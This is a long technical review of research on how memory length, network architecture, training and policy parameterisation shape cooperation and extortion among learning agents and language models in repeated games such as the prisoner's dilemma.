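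Larger groups can make cooperation harder. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 deep Q-learners on a graph and had each play the prisoner's dilemma with randomly assigned neighbours. Every agent saw its current opponent's last move, so all of them could have played tit-for-tat. On random graphs, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between two agents exceeded about 0.2. Sparser graphs, with fewer neighbours and longer paths between agents, produced more cooperation. The agents' neural network architecture was the same in all of these runs.

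### What a long memory can gain from a short one

Longer memory might seem to give an agent an advantage over a partner that remembers less. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that in one important sense it does not. Suppose two players repeat the same game indefinitely, with the same moves and payoffs, and one of them, X, uses a fixed strategy that looks back only one round. Then for any strategy the other player, Y, might use, however long its memory, there is a one-round strategy that gives both players the same long-run average payoffs against X. The shorter-memory player, in their words, "in effect sets the rules of the game". (The paper is better known for its extortionate strategies, which secure a larger share of the gains from cooperation.)

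The proof works by averaging. Suppose X plays tit-for-tat and Y defects in every fourth round, which requires Y to keep count. Over four rounds Y earns −1, 1, 1 and 2, an average of 0.75, and X averages the same. Y cooperates again after one of the two rounds of mutual cooperation and defects after the other. A player that cannot count can replace Y by tossing a fair coin to choose its move after mutual cooperation and cooperating after anything else. Against tit-for-tat, each combination of moves then occurs as often as before, so both players still average 0.75.

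The replacement works only against that particular X. Against a partner that always cooperates, the counting player defects in a quarter of rounds and earns 1.25 on average, while the coin-tosser defects in a third of rounds and earns 1.33. An agent that meets many partners would need a different short-memory replacement for each, and it would need to know which partner it was facing. It can use a longer history to work that out. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, found that limited memory hurts one-round strategies when they face several opponents, and that optimised strategies with longer memory can outperform them. In the population games of *The Art of War* (2014), a player that used the history to identify its opponents could invade essentially all known one-round strategies.

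The theorem also assumes that X's strategy stays fixed, whereas a learning agent changes in response to what happens, and it concerns long-run averages, whereas real matches end. It is therefore not a reason to avoid giving learning agents long memories. But it does imply that even a partner capable of elaborate reciprocity can only play a series of one-round games against an agent without memory. An agent that remembers one round does much better. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, show that players who react to their opponent's last *n* moves can sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium even if the opponent remembers more.

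### Lookup tables, state machines and networks

How agents store their memories may matter even when they can remember the same things. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared Q-learners that used lookup tables, indexed by the last few moves, with ones that used recurrent networks, which could in theory retain information from any earlier round. Every learner learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. They all had difficulty against another learner, and those with lookup tables, longer histories and longer exploration did best.

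The agents that could in theory remember more did worse. A likely reason is that a recurrent network has to learn what to store while its partner is changing, whereas a table has its history laid out from the start. Correcting a network's response to one situation also tends to change its responses to others, which may also have contributed. But these recurrent networks date from the year before the LSTM appeared, and current ones are much easier to train.

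Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared more kinds of memory and took the partner's learning out of the problem. They trained strategies against a library of more than 170 fixed opponents, using evolutionary and particle swarm algorithms, which try out many variants and keep or move towards the best. The main forms were:

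- a lookup table with 64 entries, indexed by the opponent's first two moves, its last two moves and the player's own last two
- a finite-state machine, which is always in one of 16 states and uses its state and the opponent's last move to choose its next move and next state
- a hidden Markov model with five states, which is similar but chooses its moves and states by chance
- a feedforward network with five hidden units, which received 17 facts about the match so far, including recent moves and each side's total number of cooperations and defections.

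Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies, in matches of 200 rounds, and repeated it 50,000 times. Tit-for-tat never won. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points a round. The lookup table averaged 2.955, the hidden Markov model 2.954, the finite-state machine 2.952 and the best network 2.912. A trained strategy that remembered only the previous round still averaged 2.901.

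The differences are small, and the top strategies behaved alike. They never defected first, retaliated quickly, and exploited weaker strategies that tried to defect. Three very different ways of storing the past led to similar behaviour, which is good evidence that the behaviour does not depend on the form of memory, at least for strategies trained to score well against these opponents. The network's slightly lower score is harder to interpret, because its inputs differed as well as its structure, and the search may have missed better weights. When Harper and colleagues reversed 5 per cent of moves at random, the ranking changed, and a hand-designed strategy that models its opponent came first.

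A companion study shows that results depend heavily on what the strategies are trained for. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) simulated small populations in which higher-earning strategies were more likely to reproduce and each newcomer replaced a randomly chosen member. They trained three finite-state machines to take over such populations from an even split with a rival strategy.

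Two of the three, each with 16 states, evolved a secret handshake that nobody had programmed. One opened every match by cooperating twice and then defecting. If the opponent did the same, it began to cooperate; otherwise it almost never did. The other opened with cooperation followed by defection, and defected against nearly everyone except players with a similar opening. Memory made this possible because a machine can move to one state after a correct handshake and another after a wrong one, and so retain the result for the rest of the match.

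Harper and colleagues' best finite-state machine also had 16 states, but it was trained for points and never defected first. It cooperated with any willing partner, while the others, which had the same form of memory but a different training objective, cooperated mostly with copies of themselves. It was also better at invading. A single copy took over a population of seven with an average probability of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for a strategy with no advantage. Strategies with handshakes were best at resisting invasion.

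The third machine had eight states, trained with 1 per cent of moves reversed, and developed no handshake. Noise may be the reason, since a single reversed move would spoil the signal. But the machine also had fewer states and trained in a smaller population, so the cause is unclear.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

*Opponent Modeling and Value of Information in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 ICML paper, is the most direct recent comparison of networks. It tests four kinds of agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The first had a recurrent network, the second a standard transformer, and the third a transformer with a fixed wave-like code for each move's position and a dedicated slot for summarising the sequence. The fourth was a feedforward network that received only summary figures on how often the players had cooperated, not the sequence of moves. All four learned by a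 refined form of deep Q-learning against a collection of scripted opponents.

With equal training budgets, the recurrent agent consistently earned more than both transformers. Reading the history with the small transformers added almost nothing beyond the summary figures, while reading it with the recurrent network added a substantial amount. The recurrent agent's advantage came mainly against opponents that retaliate or adapt. The transformers did better against strategies that look for patterns in their opponent's play.

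The researchers measured the value of knowing the opponent as the difference in reward between an agent and a chosen reference, calculated for each strategy and then averaged. They also trained agents that were given the opponent's family or exact identity, to see how much of the difference came from not knowing who the opponent was.

A tit-for-tat player, which learns nothing, earned nearly as much as the recurrent agents and more than either transformer. In this game and against these opponents, learned memory therefore adds little to this fixed rule. The result for transformers covers only small models with limited training. Transformers assume less about the order of events than recurrent networks do and may need more experience to make up for it, so more training could change the ranking.

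A similar ranking appears in a game with no opportunity to cooperate. The supplement to *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament of 54 agents playing rock-paper-scissors. Recurrent networks that predicted the opponent's next move did well, while the transformers lost on balance in all eight configurations. Part of the difference may come from the training schedule, because the recurrent networks updated their weights after every round and the transformers only after every 64. But if recurrent networks also do better at rock-paper-scissors, their success in the prisoner's dilemma may come more from predicting opponents than from a disposition to cooperate.

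### Payoffs and cooperation rates

High earnings against scripted opponents show that an agent identifies their strategies well, not that it cooperates. Suppose half the opponents always cooperate and half play tit-for-tat, in the game with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. An agent that plays tit-for-tat cooperates with everyone and averages 1 point a round. An agent that identifies its opponents correctly will exploit the unconditional cooperators for 2 points and cooperate with the others for 1, averaging about 1.5 points while cooperating with only half of its partners. If all the opponents retaliated, identifying their strategies better would instead lead to more cooperation.

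The recurrent agents' advantage over retaliatory opponents at ICML is therefore consistent with their having cooperated more with those opponents, but a difference in earnings cannot establish that they did. It would be more useful to know *a* and *b*, the rates at which an agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated and after its partner has defected, and researchers could report both for any architecture.

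Son and colleagues measured cooperation in a second experiment, which varied how many of an opponent's past moves the agents saw. The 32 agents could now choose their partners. All had feedforward networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. Before each game, they saw their opponent's last move, last five moves or last ten moves, and some also received a code identifying the opponent. They ran each of the six combinations of history length and code 20 times, for 200,000 rounds.

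Without the code, the length of the history had no statistically significant effect on how often both players cooperated. With the code, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent of interactions when agents saw one past move, but was above 50 per cent when they saw five or ten. Son and colleagues argue that identifying other agents lets defectors seek out unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliate, and that a longer history weakens this effect. If so, information about other agents' identities can reduce cooperation, while more information about their past conduct can restore it. Every agent saw at least one past move, so the experiment does not measure the effect of going from no memory to some.

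## Agents that adapt to their partner from the history they can see

An agent with fixed weights can still adapt to its partner during a match, because its next move can depend on everything it has seen so far. Researchers call this in-context learning. It also lets a partner teach the agent to accept a bad deal. In one series of experiments, this pressure from partners led selfish agents to cooperate. In another, language models cooperated less when they could see more of the past.

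### Learning with fixed weights

Ordinary learning changes a network's weights, while in-context learning keeps them fixed and relies on the history the network receives. That history grows each round, so the same network can behave differently in round 50 than in round 1.

Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Its partner always cooperates, always defects or plays tit-for-tat, and the agent does not know which. The agent defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. In those rounds the cooperator cooperates twice, the defector defects twice, and the tit-for-tat player cooperates and then defects, so the agent can identify its partner. From the third round it cooperates with the tit-for-tat player and defects against the other two. It scores 199 against the cooperator, −1 against the defector and 99 against tit-for-tat.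 An agent that knew its partner from the start could score 200, 0 and about 100.

A fixed rule that depends only on the last round cannot do this. To exploit the cooperator, it has to keep defecting after it defects and its partner cooperates. To protect itself from the defector, it has to keep defecting after mutual defection. If it opens by defecting against tit-for-tat, it will therefore defect forever. If it opens by cooperating, it has to keep cooperating after mutual cooperation to sustain cooperation with tit-for-tat, so it never exploits the unconditional cooperator.

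If an agent tests its partner in the opening rounds, a recurrent network can keep the result in its internal state, and a transformer can attend to those rounds later. Nobody needs to program the test. If the agent meets many kinds of partner in training, it earns more reward by testing them well, so training moves its weights towards values that produce a good test.

### Extortion

An adaptive partner is vulnerable to the extortion that Press and Dyson described, in which the extortioner makes cooperation the partner's best reply but keeps most of the gains.

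An extortionate agent might cooperate 80 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always defects soon earns nothing. A partner that always cooperates loses 1 point every round and receives 2 points in 80 per cent of rounds, for an average of 0.6 per round. Cooperating is therefore the partner's best reply, provided its discount factor is above 0.625. The extortionate agent receives 2 points every round and loses 1 point in 80 per cent of them, for an average of 1.2, more than the 1 point it would get from mutual cooperation.

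The extortioner can cooperate even less, as long as its rate stays above one half. At one half, the partner gains nothing by cooperating.

| Extortioner's rate of cooperation after the partner cooperates | Partner's average | Extortioner's average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (tit-for-tat) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 1.4 | 7 |

Extortion fails against a partner that does not adapt. An unconditional defector earns nothing from an extortioner, but the extortioner earns nothing either.

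### How extortion can turn into cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) shows how agents can move from extortion to cooperation. A naive learner adjusts its weights after each batch of games to earn more within a game. A learning-aware agent tries to maximize its total reward over a long series of games, so it has a reason to influence what the naive learner learns.

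The researchers first represented each policy as a table of five numbers instead of a neural network. The numbers were the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Because these policies were so simple, the researchers could calculate the expected reward exactly.

Even when they started out as pure defectors, learning-aware agents learned to extort naive ones. A defector earns nothing from another defector, but if the learning-aware agent sometimes rewards cooperation, the naive learner starts to cooperate and the agent can exploit it. Meulemans and colleagues fitted the formula for extortion strategies to the policies from 64 training runs. The formula fit these policies well, though not perfectly, and fit random policies badly.

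They then had the extortioners play each other. Two of the 80 per cent extortioners described above would do badly together, because each cooperates with 0.8 times the probability that the other cooperated a round earlier. After 20 rounds, they would cooperate only about 1 per cent of the time. But each also rewards the other for cooperating, so each can earn more by cooperating more often. In the experiment, the extortion policies became cooperative.

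The order matters, because learning-aware agents that trained only with one another never escaped mutual defection. An agent in such a group never sees a partner learn between games, so it has no evidence that rewarding cooperation will increase its own reward. In a mixed group, training with naive learners moves the agents from defection towards extortion, and training with other learning-aware agents then moves them towards cooperation. Neither pure defection nor tit-for-tat is an equilibrium in the mixed group. Tit-for-tat is not one because a slightly different policy teaches naive learners faster, but agents that started from tit-for-tat still ended up cooperating fully with each other.

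Meulemans and colleagues repeated the experiment with neural networks. They used a small version of Hawk, a recurrent network designed to process long sequences efficiently, with one recurrent block 32 units wide. Each series consisted of 20 games of 10 rounds. The learning-aware agents saw the whole series, while the naive learners had the same network but saw only the current game. Three quarters of a learning-aware agent's opponents were naive, and its input did not indicate which kind it was facing. The learning-aware agents again extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. When there were no naive learners in the pool, they again failed to cooperate.

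The results also held in CleanUp-lite, a game in which two agents share a grid of 20 squares with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Apples grow more slowly when the river is dirty, so each agent benefits when the other cleans it. Each can also fire a beam that freezes the other for five steps. Learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and fire less. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods, because there were more apples to share. Learning-aware agents paired with each other divided the cleaning more evenly and fired less than agents trained by the other methods.

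### Extortion within a single match

In these experiments the naive learner adapts by changing its weights between games. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed the naive learners. They reasoned that an agent that adapts in context is already a naive learner on a short timescale, and can also learn to extort through slower changes to its weights.

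Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs used above. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent and half against a random table of five probabilities. On average, these tables are no more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects, so an agent that ignored its partner's moves would earn more by defecting against all of them. To earn more than that, it has to find out which tables respond to cooperation, and the history of the match is its only information about its partner.

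Every learning agent used a GRU, a common recurrent network, with an internal state of 128 numbers. Weis and colleagues trained some agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method, and others with a method they call predictive policy improvement, which trains the network to predict the whole course of a match, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards actions that lead to higher reward. The network for this method first learned from 200,000 games between random tables. With both methods, the agents came to cooperate with each other across ten random seeds.

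Weis and colleagues then took the process apart.

1. They trained an agent only against random tables. It learned to identify its opponent and settle on the best response within a match.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because the frozen agent still adapted within each match and could learn that giving in paid better than resisting.
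3. They took two of these extortioners and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a match, and the weight updates then made the change permanent.

The A2C agents were less reliable. In the second step the new agent earned about 1.25 points a round, compared with about 0.9 under the predictive method, but its play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complicated trick that worked on one opponent. In the third step the A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but with some seeds they fell back into mutual defection. The full mixture of partners therefore gave more consistent results than the separate steps meant to explain it.

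### The network or the partners

Two further tests in the same study show that the outcome depends heavily on the agents' training partners. In both, agents that trained only with another learning agent ended in mutual defection. The test with the predictive method also changed the initial training data, but the A2C test changed only the partners.

In the other test, the random tables stayed in the pool but the agents received a description of their opponent at the start of each match, and they also defected. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can keep a separate policy for learners, and that policy never has to adapt to anyone. A varied pool therefore leads to cooperation only if the agents also have to work out who they are playing.

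These tests all used the same GRU, and neither Weis and colleagues nor Meulemans and colleagues report trying another kind of neural network, so the tests cannot show whether cooperation depends on the GRU. The five-number tables show that the general mechanism needs no neural network when partners adapt by changing their weights. Adapting within a match requires more of the history than the last round, but a feedforward network that sees a window of past moves might be able to do this. A simple test would be to train such networks with windows of different lengths, along with a transformer, against the pool that Weis and colleagues used.

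The learning rule mattered even with the network held fixed. Meulemans and colleagues trained the same Hawk network with an earlier method, M-FOS, and the whole group defected. A naive learner updates its weights from 16 games at once, and M-FOS gives the reward from the current game 16 times too much weight relative to the later games that the update will affect, so the benefit of teaching the partner nearly disappears from the training signal. M-FOS had previously produced cooperation with small tables and exactly calculated rewards, so these two results alone could be misread as showing that the neural network caused the defection.

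Some evidence suggests that transformers can do the separate parts. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained transformer-based language models to influence partners that were also learning. The models steered partners into outcomes that favoured the models in the prisoner's dilemma, and into mutually beneficial outcomes in the Stag Hunt and a modified prisoner's dilemma. *CooT* (2025) trained a transformer on records of varied partners and the best response to each. The transformer then adapted to new partners without changing its weights, but it was tested on cooking and football games in which players share a goal and have nothing to gain from extortion. Neither study tests the whole sequence from varied partners to extortion to cooperation.

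### Language models that see more of the past

Weis and colleagues suggest that their result could extend to large language models, which already learn in context and train on very diverse data. Results are less encouraging for language models that have not trained on the game in this way. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds appeared in the prompt, from 0 to 80 in nine steps. They tested seven models in four games, with three runs of each combination. They instructed the models to maximise their long-run total and told them that another round would follow with 99 per cent probability, which is easily high enough that reciprocity could increase that total.

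The games included the prisoner's dilemma and a two-player trust game. In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, and claiming 5 counts as cooperating. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it gets 2 points more and the other gets 2 points less.

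With no history, most models rarely cooperated in the public goods and trust games. A short history usually increased cooperation. Extending the history beyond two rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Liu and colleagues call this decline the memory curse. The examples below show how much the effect varied.

| Cooperation rate (%) | 2 rounds visible | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
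|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-7B, prisoner's dilemma | 96.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 85.3 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 98.0 | 92.0 | 99.2 | 98.3 |

GPT-OSS-20B lost most of its cooperation when the visible history grew from three rounds to five, so even a short history reduced this model's cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma was the least affected game. Cooperation declined there in only two of the seven models, compared with five in both the public goods game and the Traveller's Dilemma, and six in the trust game.

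Liu and colleagues call a combination immune if cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or above at every history length, which can only mean lengths of two rounds or more, and cursed otherwise. The 18 cursed combinations include Mistral-7B in the prisoner's dilemma. They first describe it as a consistent cooperator in that game, but later in the text and in the appendix they class it as cursed in all four games. The later description fits their rule, because its cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma falls below 95 per cent at five rounds. They class Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as immune in the trust game, although its rate dipped below the threshold to 90.2 per cent at ten rounds. From 2 to 80 visible rounds, cooperation fell in all 18 cursed combinations, but the drop ranged from 3.0 percentage points for Mistral-7B in the trust game to 85.4 for GPT-OSS-120B in the same game.

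### Why a longer record can hurt

If a model sees only the last two rounds, a defection drops out of its prompt after two more rounds, so short memory works as a crude form of forgiveness. With 80 rounds visible, the defection stays in the prompt for 80 rounds, along with any retaliation that followed.

Matches between players with different memory lengths support this. Liu and colleagues had two copies of the same model play the trust game, one seeing 2 past rounds and the other 80. The copy that saw 80 rounds cooperated less in all five models tested, by 10.3 to 28.1 percentage points. The gap was largest in Llama-4-Scout-17B, where that copy cooperated 4.2 per cent of the time and the other 32.3 per cent. The two copies had the same weights and were in the same match, so the difference comes from the history each could see.

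Liu and colleagues next tested whether the length of the prompt or its content caused the low cooperation. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds in view but replaced all except the two most recent with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent in Llama-3.3-70B, from 9.5 to 84.0 per cent in Gemma-3-12B and from 3.4 to 36.3 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B. With 40 real rounds in view, much of the improvement disappeared.

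This rules out length alone as the cause. But in all five models, the invented record also produced more cooperation than a real record of two rounds. Gemma-3-12B had cooperated 51.2 per cent of the time with two real rounds visible. The invented rounds therefore both hid old defections and gave the model false evidence that its partner was reliable, and it is sensible for a model to respond to such evidence. A long history seems to strengthen whatever pattern it contains.

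In the third test, Liu and colleagues changed Mistral-7B's weights but not its architecture, fine-tuning it on 1,751 examples of reasoning about future benefits in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history visible, cooperation rose by 49.6 points in that game. It also rose in three games absent from the fine-tuning data, by 14.7 points in the prisoner's dilemma, 65.2 in the trust game and 79.3 in the Traveller's Dilemma.

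It is less certain whether the model learned to think ahead or simply to cooperate. The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning, not for the action taken, but in a pool filtered for that style 98 per cent ended in cooperation anyway. Fine-tuning a second model on equally cooperative examples with a different style of reasoning would help to show which it learned. Matches against a defector would also help, because copies of a model could cooperate almost perfectly with each other either by reciprocating or by cooperating with everyone.

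In the last test the models gave only their action, without written reasoning. This often reduced the decline in cooperation, but did not always prevent it. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100 per cent of trust-game decisions, compared with 6.9 per cent when it reasoned first, the largest difference Liu and colleagues found for this model. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B still fell from 96.8 per cent cooperation at two rounds to 25.3 per cent at 80 without reasoning. For most history lengths, Gemma-3-12B never contributed in the public goods game without reasoning, whereas with reasoning it contributed at least half the time from two rounds upwards.

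### Same architecture, different training

Each model was tested with different amounts of visible history, so the effect of history can be measured without comparing different networks. Comparisons between the seven models are much harder to interpret because the models, though all transformers, differ simultaneously in size, training data, fine-tuning and design details. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B come from the same company and behave in opposite ways in the prisoner's dilemma, but both stop cooperating in the trust game. These results are not enough to identify an effect of architecture, or even of size.

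A more useful comparison changes the training within one model family. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from much of the same group, compares three versions of a model in each of seven open families: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and one further trained on preferences or rewards. These later stages change the weights but not the architecture. Copies of each model played seven games for 200 rounds, with either 2 or 40 past rounds visible.

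In the six games with two actions, the longer history reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after fine-tuning on examples and 11 points after the last training stage. Cooperation rose with more history in five of the seven base models. Most of the memory curse in these families therefore appeared during the first stage of fine-tuning.

Base models may resist the memory curse partly because they respond little to the game, so their resistance does not show that they are better reciprocators. With 40 rounds visible in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated between 52.9 and 54.3 per cent of the time at every payoff tested, which is close to random choice. Their cooperation barely changed even though the benefit of cooperation to others more than halved relative to its cost. The later versions cooperated less than 16 per cent of the time in this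 game, but in most of the games their choices responded more to the payoffs.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the layers of one such pair, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. It used the logit lens, which estimates the answer a network would give if it stopped at an intermediate layer. In the prisoner's dilemma, the base model's leaning towards cooperation passed 0.60 by layer 13, peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and lasted through the final layer. In the tuned model, the final layer shifted the answer back towards defection. The two networks have the same architecture, and instruction tuning restrained an existing cooperative tendency.

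Evidence on reasoning is more mixed. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in six economic games. The reasoning models cooperated less, and groups with more of them earned less over repeated play. This agrees with *Corrupted by Reasoning*, but finished models differ in more than whether they reason. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without its thinking mode and 26.5 per cent with it. Changes between generations were much larger. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. A new generation may change both architecture and training, so these results do not separate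 their effects.

That study also shows that models with similar overall cooperation rates can follow different policies. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both cooperated in more than half of their decisions over ten-round games. In the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did. Gemini seems to cooperate in order to influence its partner's later behaviour. The prompt stated the number of rounds, but a model might still cooperate in the last round because it did not consider that the game was ending.

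Language models may also respond to extortion differently than the agents that Weis and colleagues trained. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three reasoning models cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with generous partners but only 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones. They weighted the partner's strategy more heavily than non-reasoning models did. A patient player does best by giving in to an extortioner like the one in the example above. Language models might refuse because they miscalculate, plan over a short horizon or have learned an aversion to unfair deals. If they do, extorting them earns nothing, and the second step of the route to cooperation fails.

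## How a policy is stored in weights, and whether agents share them

Training changes an agent's behaviour by changing its weights. The way those weights encode the agent's policy is called the policy's parameterisation. Two agents that play identically but have different parameterisations can therefore play differently after learning from the same game by the same rule.

### How rescaling a weight changes a learning step

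Suppose an agent's policy is a single number p, its probability of cooperating. Its expected reward rises by 3 points per unit of p. The agent learns by gradient ascent, which changes each weight by the slope of the reward times a step size, here 0.01. If the weight is p itself, each update raises p by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03.

Now suppose the programmer stores v, where p = 2v. Changing v by one unit changes p by two, so the slope with respect to v is 6 and v rises by 0.06. That raises p by 0.12, four times as much as before. One factor of 2 comes from the steeper slope and the other from converting v back into p.

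When a policy is described by a single number, its parameterisation changes only the speed of learning, and a smaller step size corrects this. When a policy is described by many numbers, the parameterisation can amplify some changes more than others and link the agent's responses to different situations. The same experience can then change behaviour in a different direction, which no single step size can correct.

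### LOLA

An ordinary learner treats its partner as fixed. LOLA, short for *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), is a method that anticipates the partner's next update. Agent 1 adjusts its weights θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (slope of V₂ with respect to θ₂)

V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected rewards, and Δθ₂ is agent 2's predicted learning step. That step depends on θ₁ because agent 1's behaviour affects what agent 2 learns. LOLA accounts for this dependence, so its update has a direct part, the effect on agent 1's reward if agent 2 stays the same, and an indirect part, the effect through what agent 2 learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, the direct part favours defection, but the indirect part can favour reciprocity, since agent 2 learns to cooperate when cooperating raises its reward. In the original experiments, LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat,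 while naive learners defected.

Rescaling matters more here than for an ordinary learner. Suppose the direct part pushes agent 1 towards defection with strength 1 and the indirect part pushes it towards cooperation with strength 0.5, so it moves towards defection. Writing the partner's policy as v instead of p doesn't change the partner's behaviour, but it makes the step agent 1 expects from the partner four times as large. The indirect part grows to about 2, so agent 1 moves towards cooperation instead.

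*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* notes that LOLA also assumes knowledge of the partner's learning rule and considers only the immediate effect on the partner's update. *COLA* (2022) points out that when two LOLA agents learn together, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. Correcting that assumption would not by itself remove LOLA's sensitivity to parameterisation.

### The same policies in a different table

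*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) tested this sensitivity in a contribution game. Each of two players chooses whether to contribute 1 point to a pool, which is multiplied by f and split equally. With f = 1.33 (exactly 4/3), each contribution returns 2/3 of a point to each player. If both contribute, each gains 4/3 − 1 = 1/3. If only one does, the contributor loses 1/3 and the other gains 2/3. If neither does, both get 0. These payoffs are one third of T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always earns a player 1/3 of a point more than contributing.

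Zhao and colleagues stored agents' policies in three ways. The agents saw only the previous round. The plain table had five numbers, which set the agent's leaning towards cooperation in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The neural network took both players' last moves as input. The transformed table also had five numbers, but twice the number for "I cooperated and my partner defected" was subtracted from the leaning in each of the other four situations. It can still represent any policy that the plain table can.

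Zhao and colleagues counted a run as having found tit-for-tat if the agents earned more than 80 per cent of the best joint reward and each cooperated less than 65 per cent of the time after its partner defected. After tuning, LOLA found tit-for-tat in all 20 runs at every f tested above 1 with the plain table, but never with the transformed table. The results for neural networks fell in between and were worst at low values of f. The paper plots the share of network runs that succeeded but doesn't give the figures. It does give the average policies, which this table shows for f = 1.33, both for LOLA and for POLA, the method the paper proposed as a remedy.

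| Chance of cooperating (%) | After both cooperated | After only the partner cooperated | After only the agent cooperated | After both defected | First round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner, table | 19 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| LOLA, table | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| LOLA, neural network | 41 | 35 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| LOLA, transformed table | 0 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| POLA, table | 100 | 96 | 8 | 13 | 94 |
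| POLA, neural network | 99 | 85 | 45 | 2 | 68 |
| POLA, transformed table | 100 | 99 | 30 | 18 | 76 |

The 41 per cent for LOLA with a neural network is an average over runs. The agents probably learned to cooperate in some runs and not in others. The figure also depends strongly on the payoffs. It was 3 per cent at f = 1.1, where mutual cooperation earns only 0.1 points, and 97 per cent at f = 1.6.

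A calculation suggests why the transformed table fails. Suppose an update to the plain table would lower the agent's tendency to cooperate after mutual defection by one unit and change nothing else. In the transformed table, the same update lowers that tendency by five units, lowers the tendency to cooperate after mutual cooperation by four, and raises it after being exploited by two. Tit-for-tat requires defecting after mutual defection and cooperating after mutual cooperation, but here learning either one undermines the other. The final policy fits this account, because it cooperates only after being exploited, which never happens to an agent that always defects.

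In another test, Zhao and colleagues took two neural networks that had the same architecture and produced the same policy, but had different weights. After a single LOLA update, their policies were very different. Knowing an agent's architecture and its exact current behaviour is therefore not enough to predict how LOLA will change its policy.

The two tables are the clearest evidence that parameterisation can change a social outcome. Both hold five numbers and can represent the same policies, so neither memory nor capacity can explain the difference in outcome. But Zhao and colleagues built the transformed table to illustrate the problem, and ordinary networks might not distort learning as badly.

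### Penalising changes in behaviour

An ordinary gradient step can be seen as a compromise between gaining reward and keeping the weights close to their old values. In the one-number example, the agent chooses the change Δw that maximises

3Δw − Δw² / (2 × 0.01)

which gives Δw = 0.03. The penalty applies to the weight, so the result depends on how the policy is stored. If it applied to the change in p instead, p would rise by 0.03 whether the programmer stored p or half of p.

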